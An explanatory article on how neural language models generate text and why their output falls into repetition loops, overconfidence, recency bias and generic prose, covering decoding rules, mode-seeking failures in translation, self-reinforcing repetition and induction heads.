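# Repetition, overconfidence, recency effects and generic text in neural language models

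## How language models produce text, and four ways the output goes wrong

Repetition, overconfidence, recency effects and generic text are four common failures of neural language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model sometimes repeats the same sentence until it reaches a length limit. It can give answers with more certainty than their accuracy warrants. It can give more weight to the end of its input than to equally good evidence earlier on, and it can produce bland, all-purpose text when the request called for something specific. All four failures stem from the way a model produces text.

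### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model works on tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

The model takes the text so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. In the textbook's toy example, which has a vocabulary of four words, the context "So long and thanks for" yields "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A program then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the network computes a new distribution. If the program picked "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77. The network processes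 the added token just as it processes the words a person typed.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. In the toy example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The probabilities themselves come from training on an enormous quantity of human text, mostly from the web. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure looks up the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

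$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A token that had probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one that had probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so giving a near-zero probability to something people actually write raises L a lot. Lowering L is the same as raising the probability (the "likelihood") of the training text as a whole, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. Exponentiating L gives perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable for the model.

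During this training, the context is always the real text. Even when the network's best guess is wrong, the next prediction is based on what the human wrote, so the network gets no practice at continuing from its own output. The loss also scores tokens one at a time, with no term for whether the passage as a whole is dull or repetitive.

### Attention

A transformer, the standard kind of neural network for large language models, computes the distribution from the context. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the context and revises these vectors layer by layer. In the attention step, information from other positions is added to a position's vector. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the vector for "it" should include information from both "chicken" and "road", since the sentence could continue with "was too tired"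 or "was too wide". The network computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds up their contents in proportion to the weights: $a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the content from position j and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight at position i.

To compute the weights, the network uses matrices learned in training to turn the current vector into a "query" and each available vector into a "key". The score of a pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the total is fixed, more weight on one position leaves less for the others. The sum itself has no built-in bias towards near positions. Token order affects the result through the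 restriction to earlier positions, the position information that the network adds to the tokens, and the patterns that the matrices learned from the training text. A transformer runs many such units, called heads, side by side, and some of them specialise. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next.

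### Decoding

The network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and decoding is the rule that turns these distributions into text. Suppose the context is "She poured the tea into the" and only six tokens can come next. The second column below gives an invented distribution, and the columns after it give the chance of each token under different decoding rules.

| Next token | Model's distribution | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
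|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 40% | 61.5% | 27.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| pot | 25% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 31.3% | 27.8% |
| mug | 15% | 8.6% | 17.0% | 18.8% | 16.7% |
| sink | 10% | 3.8% | 13.9% | 0 | 11.1% |
| bowl | 6% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| river | 4% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it continues a given prompt the same way every time. Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as "generic and often quite repetitive". Beam search keeps several partial texts at once to look for a whole text of high probability. It works well in translation, where the source sentence determines most of the output.

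The obvious alternative is to draw at random from the model's distribution, which would send the tea into the river one time in 25. Real vocabularies make this worse because they contain tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but whose probabilities add up. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) call these tokens the "unreliable tail" in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. If bad tokens held just 2% of the probability at each step, fewer than 2 in 100 passages of 200 tokens would contain none. A bad token also stays in the context and affects everything the model generates after it.

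Temperature reshapes the whole distribution. The network first produces a raw score $u_x$ for each token x, and the program divides the scores by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

$$P_T(x)=\frac{\exp(u_x/T)}{\sum_y \exp(u_y/T)}$$

At T = 1, the distribution is unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more probable and the rest less so, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Above 1, the distribution flattens, so unlikely tokens such as "river" become more probable.

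Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the table, the top three tokens add up to only 80%, so top-p also keeps "sink". Dividing each kept probability by the new total of 0.90 gives the last column. The number of tokens top-p keeps depends on the shape of the distribution, while top-k always keeps the same number. After "To be or not to", a model might put 97% on "be". Top-p with p = 0.85 would then keep only that token, while top-k with k = 3 would also keep two implausible ones. Where hundreds of words are reasonable, k = 3 would drop nearly all of them.

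The choice of decoding rule still matters for recent models. For the open model Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode, NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and advises against greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions". Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* tells developers to try a higher temperature if responses are too generic or if the model never stops writing, so it recommends the same change for two of the four failures. Some newer commercial models no longer let users set the temperature. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. The provider chooses the rule for these models, so a user who gets bland text has to change the prompt instead.

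### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

A model that has had only the training described so far is called a base model. It continues text, which is often not what a person wants. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's family of models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model replied, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a sensible continuation, since requests like this do appear in lists.

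Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model is trained on many instructions paired with good responses and learns to predict the tokens of each response, using the same loss as in pretraining. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks the better response in each pair, and training shifts probability towards it. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a correct result earns a reward.

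RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training, distinguishes instruction tuning, which teaches a format and often particular sequences of tokens, from preference tuning, which changes whole responses. Post-training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.4 is an estimate of how often human text would continue that way. Training on a reward raises the probability of whatever scores well, even if people rarely write it. Post-training can therefore repair a failure of the base model or add a new one.

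### The four failures

A loop is output that repeats the same span until something stops it. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models that engineers have pruned to make them smaller, gives the example "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." repeated again and again. In reasoning models, the repeated unit can be larger and less exact. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes models that keep returning to the same piece of logic, which the usual filters for repeated strings in training data miss. Loops also waste computing time, because the model never produces the token that ends a response. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), who build models for transcribing scanned documents, found that one looping request can nearly double the computing time for a whole set of requests.

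A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy over many answers. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions about bridges in the style of "It opened in 1931; I am 95% sure", and sixty of the answers are right. At 95% confidence, we would expect about five wrong answers, so forty is far too many. Confidence here can mean what the model states in words or numbers, or the probability it computes for its answer, and the two may differ. Tone is a poorer guide than either. Chen (2026), in *Language Models*, shows GPT-2, a model from 2019, continuing a line about the coding course AddisCoder. GPT-2 describes a founder, his professorship and his teaching career in the even tone of a news report, but almost all of it is made up. The passage contains no estimate of its reliability, yet a reader could easily take it as fact.

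Recency bias gives information more weight because it appears near the end of the context. Suppose two witnesses describe a blue car, a third, equally reliable witness describes a red one, and the model concludes that the car was red. If the third statement is moved to the top, the model concludes that the car was blue. This shows bias because only the order of the statements changed. Preferring later text is not always a mistake. Red would have been the right answer if the third witness had been correcting the other two.

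Generic text would fit many contexts and contains little that is specific to its own. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, a survey of work up to 2022, illustrate it with a chatbot that answers "Do you like movies?" with "I don't know!" They propose measuring how specific a reply is by dividing its probability in its own context by its probability in another context, and averaging this ratio over many randomly chosen contexts. If "I don't know!" is as likely after most questions as after this one, it scores about 1, while a reply that is a hundred times more likely here than elsewhere scores about 100. This measure applies to a single reply. Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same open-ended request differ from one another, so measuring it requires several answers. A model that gives everyone the same quite specific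 story can do well on specificity and badly on diversity.

Unlike ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or a lost minus sign, these failures depart from a standard in a predictable direction, and they recur across models and unrelated tasks. The standard is human writing for loops and generic text, and correct use of the evidence for overconfidence and recency bias. Greedy decoding from GPT-2, for example, ended in a loop in 74% of passages, compared with 0.3% for human text. Newer models also loop. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found looping or otherwise degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs when newer models wrote without the formatting that marks a conversation. The rate was 1.9% for the DeepSeek family and 10.3% for Qwen. The repeated phrases averaged 186 characters, far too long to recur by chance. That setting is unusual, so these rates are weak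 evidence of how often a chatbot's users encounter loops. But *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) also reports verbatim loops that ran to the length limit in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, some twenty times the size of the largest GPT-2.

Much of the literature calls some of these failures "degeneration". Holtzman and colleagues meant text that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops", and Cardoso and colleagues mean repetitive or generic sequences. Neither definition covers overconfidence or recency bias, which leave the prose looking normal.

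| Failure | How researchers can measure it | Suspected stage of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Share of outputs that end in a phrase repeated at least three times | Training data, training objective, network, decoding |
| Overconfidence | Gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers (expected calibration error) | Training objective, post-training |
| Recency bias | Change in the answer when the same material comes in a different order | Network, training data |
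| Generic text | Probability of a reply in its own context against other contexts; similarity among many outputs | Training objective, post-training, decoding |

The last column lists suspected causes, and the list for loops is the longest. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts the explanations for loops into two groups: repetition in the training text and copying machinery inside the trained network. Some experiments connect the two, since repeated training data affects the induction heads themselves. To show cause and effect, though, researchers have had to train their own models, so they have tested few models and a single training recipe. It is not obvious how far their results apply to models that other laboratories built differently.

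## Why the most probable text is poor text

When a decoder searches for the text that a model rates as most probable, the result is often dull or repetitive, and sometimes blank. One might expect it to read like good human writing, because training raises the probability that the model gives to human writing.

### GPT-2 under six decoding rules

Holtzman and colleagues measured the problem with GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). They took openings of 1 to 40 tokens from web documents held out of its training data and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row. They also computed the perplexity of each text under GPT-2.

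| Text | Perplexity | Ends in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Pure sampling (no truncation) | 22.73 | 0.22% |

GPT-2's greedy output has a perplexity of 1.50, which means that the model gave the average token a probability of about two thirds, compared with about 8% for human text. Beam search seems less repetitive than greedy decoding largely because wider beams produce shorter texts. With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large tended to stop right after the opening.

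Pure sampling almost never loops, but its text is less predictable than human text and often makes no sense. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university until the end, while pure sampling wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Top-p sampling came close to human text in both repetition and predictability. On HUSE, which combines human ratings with model probabilities to judge quality and diversity together, top-p scored 0.97, pure sampling 0.67, and top-k with k = 640 0.94, so top-p had only a small lead over a well-chosen k.

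### A biased coin

Part of the explanation applies to any random process. The single most likely outcome can be unlike a typical one. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, which is eleven million times smaller. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so together they have a probability of about 8%. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97%.

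Information theorists call the runs that do turn up the typical set. The information in an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely outcomes carry more of it. Entropy is the average information per toss:

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

In a typical run of n tosses, the information per toss, $-\frac{1}{n}\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, is close to the entropy H. Typical runs of this coin have a perplexity near 1.96, and the all-heads run has a perplexity of 1.67.

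Human text resembles a typical run of tosses of a coin biased towards heads. Most of its words are fairly predictable, some are not, and there are enormously many ways to arrange the two. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which is like getting heads on every toss. Unlike coin tosses, though, tokens depend on earlier ones. GPT-2 assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so the most predictable continuation can end up repeating the phrase in a loop.

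### The empty translation

Translation should be an easier case, since beam search works well there. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. There are too many possible translations to check them all, but adding a token never raises a text's probability. Their program could therefore follow one partial translation at a time, drop it once it became less probable than the best complete translation so far, and still be guaranteed to find the most probable one.

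For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Beam search with a width of 10 scored 30.3, even though it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences.

An empty string can be more probable than a good translation. Suppose the token that ends a text has probability 0.001 at the first step, and a good translation has 20 tokens with probability 0.6 each. The whole translation then has probability 0.6²⁰, about 0.00004, so the empty string is 27 times as likely. Beam search misses the empty string because a probability of 0.001 is too low to put the end token among the top ten first tokens. The problem is worse for longer sentences. For sentences with more than 40 source tokens, the empty string was almost always the most probable translation.

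*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model assigns a higher probability to a worse translation. Here the search errors were hiding a model error. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and they found this highly unsatisfactory.

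Their follow-up tests suggest that length was the main problem. When they required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many of the most probable ones were still far too short. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, the most probable translations were good. On a subset of the sentences, exact search scored 37.9 under this condition, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

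### Is the model at fault?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame much of the problem on searching for the most probable output, or mode. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. Together, the 1,000 samples covered only 7% to 9% of the model's probability on English–German news text, and less than 1% on Sinhala and Nepali test sentences. The empty string, when it appeared at all, appeared about once in the 1,000 samples, so a text can be the model's most probable output and still be very rare.

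The random samples were mostly closer to human translations in length and word statistics than beam search output was. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and picks the one most similar on average to the rest. This rule does not pick an empty string, because an empty string resembles nothing else. With 30 samples, the rule averaged 28.8 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, against 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. Their argument explains the empty translations well, but the rule did worse than beam search on English-to-German news, where training data was plentiful, scoring 31.5 against 34.9.

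*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model's mode, its most probable output, can be bad. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations and some training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead, a good translation remains the mode as long as fewer than a third of the examples are bad. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each is so improbable that one of 10 bad outputs becomes the mode once the share of bad examples exceeds 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. A perfectly trained model would reproduce that share, so sampling from it would almost never produce a bad output.

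If this account is right, the most probable text should get worse as the number of good answers grows. Yoshida and colleagues found that pattern in LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023. Its most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. The rate was lower in two versions of the model further trained on complete responses, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco.

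Real models also make ranking mistakes that are not necessarily caused by noise in the data. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an English–German example in which the model's most probable output was the empty string and the best translation ranked tenth.

### The unreliable tail

Sampling is safe from rare bad outputs but vulnerable to small errors that can occur anywhere. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. The most probable story has no mistakes, since every word is more likely to be right than wrong. A randomly sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none.

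The unreliable tail, which contains tens of thousands of implausible tokens, does the same kind of damage to real samples. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared model samples with several human responses to the same input. They found that the samples varied too much in stories and dialogue and too little in translation and text simplification. So the model's distribution is itself inaccurate, and the direction of the error depends on the task.

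Truncation helps by cutting off the tail, but why should the discarded tokens be mostly bad ones? Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a proof based on the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Let $p_i$ be the true probability of token i and $q_i$ the model's. Assume that the model never underestimates any token by more than a certain factor, so that $q_j\ge e^{-\delta}p_j$ for every token j. All tokens other than i then have a combined model probability of at least $e^{-\delta}(1-p_i)$, which leaves at most the following for i:

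$$q_i\le 1-e^{-\delta}(1-p_i)$$

If people never write token i in this context, its true probability $p_i$ is 0 and the model's probability $q_i$ is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, so a cutoff at that level removes every such token. For example, if the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, a token that people never write can get at most 5%, and a 5% cutoff removes it.

The same cutoff would remove many good words, and practical cutoffs are much lower. One setting that Finlayson and colleagues tested never discards a token with a probability above 0.2%. The guarantee would hold there only if the model never underestimated a token's probability by more than 0.2%, which is hard to believe of GPT-2. The proof explains why cutting the tail is sensible, but not why the usual settings work as well as they do.

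A cutoff also cannot remove a bad token and keep a good one when the bad token is more probable. Finlayson and colleagues attribute some of these cases to the softmax bottleneck. The last layer of the GPT-2 models computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a vector of only about 700 to 1,200 numbers, so there are many distributions it cannot produce. They built a sampler that accounts for this limit and can reject a likely token while keeping a less likely one. It consistently beat an ordinary cutoff only at settings close to greedy decoding, and human raters preferred its output by a narrow margin.

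### Typical sampling and Grice's maxims

Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text differs from probable text because of how people communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that speakers follow in conversation, which the researchers interpreted as discouraging people from stating the obvious. A writer who follows these maxims will avoid making every word as predictable as possible. The researchers also predicted that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective would probably not solve the problem.

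In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) tested a similar hypothesis, that good text should contain about as much information as the model's entropy. They asked people to rate stories and news summaries, both human-written and generated under several decoding rules. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings than those outside that range, and the worst-rated stories mostly contained too little information.

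Locally typical sampling applies this idea to each token. It computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, ranks tokens by how close their information is to that entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. In the earlier example, "She poured the tea into the", "cup" had a probability of 40%, "pot" 25% and "mug" 15%. The entropy is 1.53, and the information in the three words is 0.92, 1.39 and 1.90, so "pot" is closest, followed by "mug" and then "cup". With a total of 0.35, the rule keeps "pot" and "mug" and drops "cup", the most probable word. With a total of 0.85, it keeps the same four words as top-p.

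In tests with GPT-2 Large on stories, typical sampling had a repetition score of 0.30 or 0.31, depending on its setting, and top-p scored 0.30 or 0.35. Human text scored 0.28. People rated the two methods almost the same, at 4.13 to 4.15 for typical sampling and 4.09 to 4.13 for top-p, with a standard error of 0.02. These results are weak evidence that dropping overly predictable words improves on top-p.

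People may well avoid stating the obvious, as Grice proposed, but maximising probability would fail even if they did not. A long series of tosses of a coin biased towards heads almost never comes up all heads, although that is the most probable sequence, and the tosses are not meant to inform anyone. Bjare and Lattner (2022), in *On the Typicality of Musical Sequences*, found that the notes in human melodies also tend to carry information close to the entropy, and a melody has no obvious facts to leave out. Meister and colleagues observed that the information in human words, minus the entropy, centres on about zero. But this difference would average zero by definition in text sampled from the model itself, so only the narrowness of the spread could be evidence of a special human habit.

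### Larger and newer models

The prediction about scale has held up better than the conjecture behind it. LLaMA-7B is about nine times the size of GPT-2 Large, and its most probable output was still usually empty. There is some evidence of improvement in translation, where Stahlberg and Byrne's rate of empty translations fell from 51.8% to 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned model.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether scale fixes the problems with pure sampling. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average information per token in its own samples equals its loss on human text. The perplexities for GPT-2 Large imply about 3.1 for the samples and 2.5 for human text, so it is not calibrated. Cao and colleagues measured the gap in four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters, using samples of up to 1,024 tokens. On encyclopedia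 articles and stories, the samples became steadily less predictable as they grew longer, and this happened about as fast in large models as in small ones. They estimate that reducing the gap tenfold would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data. On code, larger models improved moderately.

Their explanation starts from rare words and ideas. However much text a model trains on, some of these will appear only once, and a model that generates one of them may continue badly. If the frequency of the item ranked r is proportional to $1/r^{a}$, the chance of generating a one-off item shrinks with the number of training examples m as $m^{1/a-1}$. For ordinary text, a is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, so more data hardly reduces this chance. For code, a is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −1/3. The measured rates roughly agree with these values, though three datasets are few for testing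 such a law.

Chatbots nevertheless write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy much as a lower temperature does, and that it left the largest models with too little entropy. Instruction tuning and a lower temperature both raise the loss on human text, so the model covers less of what people write.

Greedy decoding works reasonably well with current models when the task has one right answer. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, tested decoding rules on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Greedy decoding solved 79.3% of the problems, top-p solved 74.4%, and top-k (k = 50) solved 72.0%. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that greedy decoding is still widely used, for instance in Google's report on Gemini.

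In open-ended writing, however, greedy decoding still produces flat text and loops, and developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Repetition can also build up across separate requests. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), models rephrased a sentence, then repeatedly rephrased the result for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, they typically settled within a few rounds on one sentence or a short cycle of near-identical ones. Sampling delayed this and produced many more distinct versions.

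### Decoding that matches the entropy

Temperature and truncation adjust the probabilities at each step without accounting for the text that could follow each token. Cao and colleagues prove that a decoder could correct the drift without raising the loss on human text if it could predict the entropy of what might follow each candidate token. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every token at every step, so they present it only as proof that such a correction is possible.

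Ahmed and Singh's method, EPIC, looks only a few tokens ahead. It multiplies each token's probability q(x) by a factor that depends on H(x), the expected entropy of the next few tokens if x comes next:

$$q'(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{-\alpha H(x)}$$

A positive α favours tokens that lead to predictable text, and a negative α favours tokens that lead to varied text. The user sets α in advance by minimising the loss on held-out text or on a larger model's output, which also brings the entropy close to its target. Looking ahead from every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so the program first uses bounds on the entropy to rule out tokens that the random draw cannot select. With a lookahead of four tokens, EPIC's output stayed close to the target entropy, while output from top-p and top-k consistently missed it.

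Ahmed and Singh then had ChatGPT-5 compare stories from each method with stories from min-p, a rule that drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. EPIC won 58% of the comparisons, top-k 54%, top-p 51% and locally typical sampling 43%. EPIC's stories were also less similar to one another than those from top-k or top-p. On GSM8K, EPIC solved 85.4% of the problems and greedy decoding solved 79.3%. All the percentages in that test are multiples of 1/82, so it probably used 82 problems. If so, EPIC solved five more than greedy decoding.

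## How a repeated phrase makes itself more likely

Each copy of a phrase in the context tends to make the next copy more probable. Researchers can measure this effect, called self-reinforcement, by writing the copies into the context themselves.

### One sentence, a hundred times

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. When the model continued an article about the Moon using greedy decoding, it repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" over and over. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence back to back, and the rate in Wikitext-103 is about 0.02%.

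To see how the probabilities change during a loop, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times and fed the result to the model. Let $p_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's l-th token when n full copies of the sentence are already in the context. For "I love oranges", $p_{0,3}$ is the probability of "oranges" after "I love", and $p_{1,3}$ is its probability after "I love oranges. I love". The researchers tracked three measures:

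- the average token probability, which is the mean of $p_{n,l}$ over the sentence;
- the rate of increased probability, which is the share of tokens with $p_{n,l}>p_{0,l}$;
- the winner rate, which is the share of tokens that have become more probable and are also the top choice at their position.

The winner rate indicates how much of the sentence greedy decoding would copy.

A single copy made more than 90% of the tokens more probable, whichever source the sentence came from. All three measures then rose with the number of copies until they levelled off. The effect doesn't depend on what the sentence means, since the probability of "rounds" climbed almost without interruption even in a meaningless string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello".

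Sentences from books and Wikipedia were more probable than the random strings to begin with, and their probability rose faster with repetition. This is a problem for greedy decoding, which tends to write the kind of sentence that reinforces itself most. According to Xu and colleagues, sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and can pick a different token in the middle of a copy.

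The results are also evidence against an earlier theory of loops, which approximated a language model as a system that predicts each token from only the previous one. Such a system would give "oranges" the same probability after "love" however many times the phrase had repeated.

Small increases per token add up to a large one for the sentence. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the effect of earlier text c on a sentence y, given a prompt q, as

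$$\Delta=\log P(y\mid c,q)-\log P(y\mid q)$$

By the chain rule, this is the sum of the increases for the individual tokens. If a copy in c makes each token of a 20-token sentence 1.3 times as likely, the whole sentence becomes about 190 times as likely.

The reason the probability stops rising is less clear. It can't exceed 1, but for some sentences it levels off well below that. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) offers a theory for a related case, in which a prompt repeats an assertion and the model may change its answer. It argues that the network's internal state converges as the number of repetitions grows without limit, so further copies eventually make hardly any difference, whether or not the answer has changed.

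Self-reinforcement also appears in other models. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found it in three open base models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a similar test on two models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats in both models.

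The researchers controlled the context in all these tests, so the results are good evidence that repetition in the context causes further repetition. The results reveal little about which parts of the network are responsible.

### How an induction head copies

The best-understood candidate is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works together with a head in an earlier layer. Take the context "I love oranges. I love":

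1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds information about each token to the vector at the next position. The vector for "oranges" now also carries the information that "love" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the vector for the second "love" into a query. This query matches the keys of positions that follow a "love", so most of the attention weight goes to "oranges".
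3. The head copies information from that position, which raises the score of "oranges" as the next token.

Once the program has added "oranges", the same steps favour the full stop, and then "I". Each copied token sets up the next one.

Copying is useful in ordinary text. A surname may be too rare for the model to have learned anything about it, but if it appears once in an article, it will probably appear again. The circuit can complete it the second time because the rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by copying. The heads form early in training, during the same short period when models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

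An induction head can keep copying past the name or phrase where a person would usually stop. It works the same way whether a person or the model wrote the earlier text.

Attention weights offer one possible reason why extra copies strengthen the effect. Suppose a sentence has 11 tokens, 200 unrelated tokens come before it, and each matching position gets 50 times the weight of any other position. With n copies in the context, the matches receive this share of the attention:

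$$\frac{50n}{50n+10n+200}$$

The share is 19% with one copy, 50% with five and 71% with twenty, and it levels off at 83%. This rise closely resembles the measured curves but can't fully explain them, because Xu and colleagues put no unrelated text before their sentences. Without it, the share would be about 83% from the first copy onwards, yet the probabilities still rose.

### Removing the heads

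Researchers often test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to predict later text. For large models, their evidence was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that the mechanism becomes more complex as models gain layers.

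A training experiment supports this. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* excluded from the training loss the tokens that a model could predict by copying. A model trained this way did 66% worse than an ordinary one at continuing repeated random sequences, and a stricter version did 89% worse. So most of this copying ability depends on training that rewards copying. But doing worse at this task doesn't mean that a model is free of loops.

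Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, took 100 greedy outputs that contained repetition and ablated attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B from the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads, 31 of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of repetitive outputs. However, removing random heads also reduced it somewhat, and removing more induction heads brought some of the repetition back.

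Removing the 31 heads that help sustain a loop also made the model much worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Doan and colleagues gave the model ten labelled examples of a pattern, such as "XHXH", and asked it to classify a new string. Without the heads, the share of true patterns it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task.

An independent blog post, *ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local …*, reports the opposite effect in GPT-2. Removing the top six induction heads from the smallest GPT-2 raised a measure of local repetition by 0.31, while removing other heads changed it by −0.02. After "The capital of India is", for instance, removing the induction heads changed the most probable next word from "home" to "India". Restoring the original activations undid nearly all of the increase in repetition.

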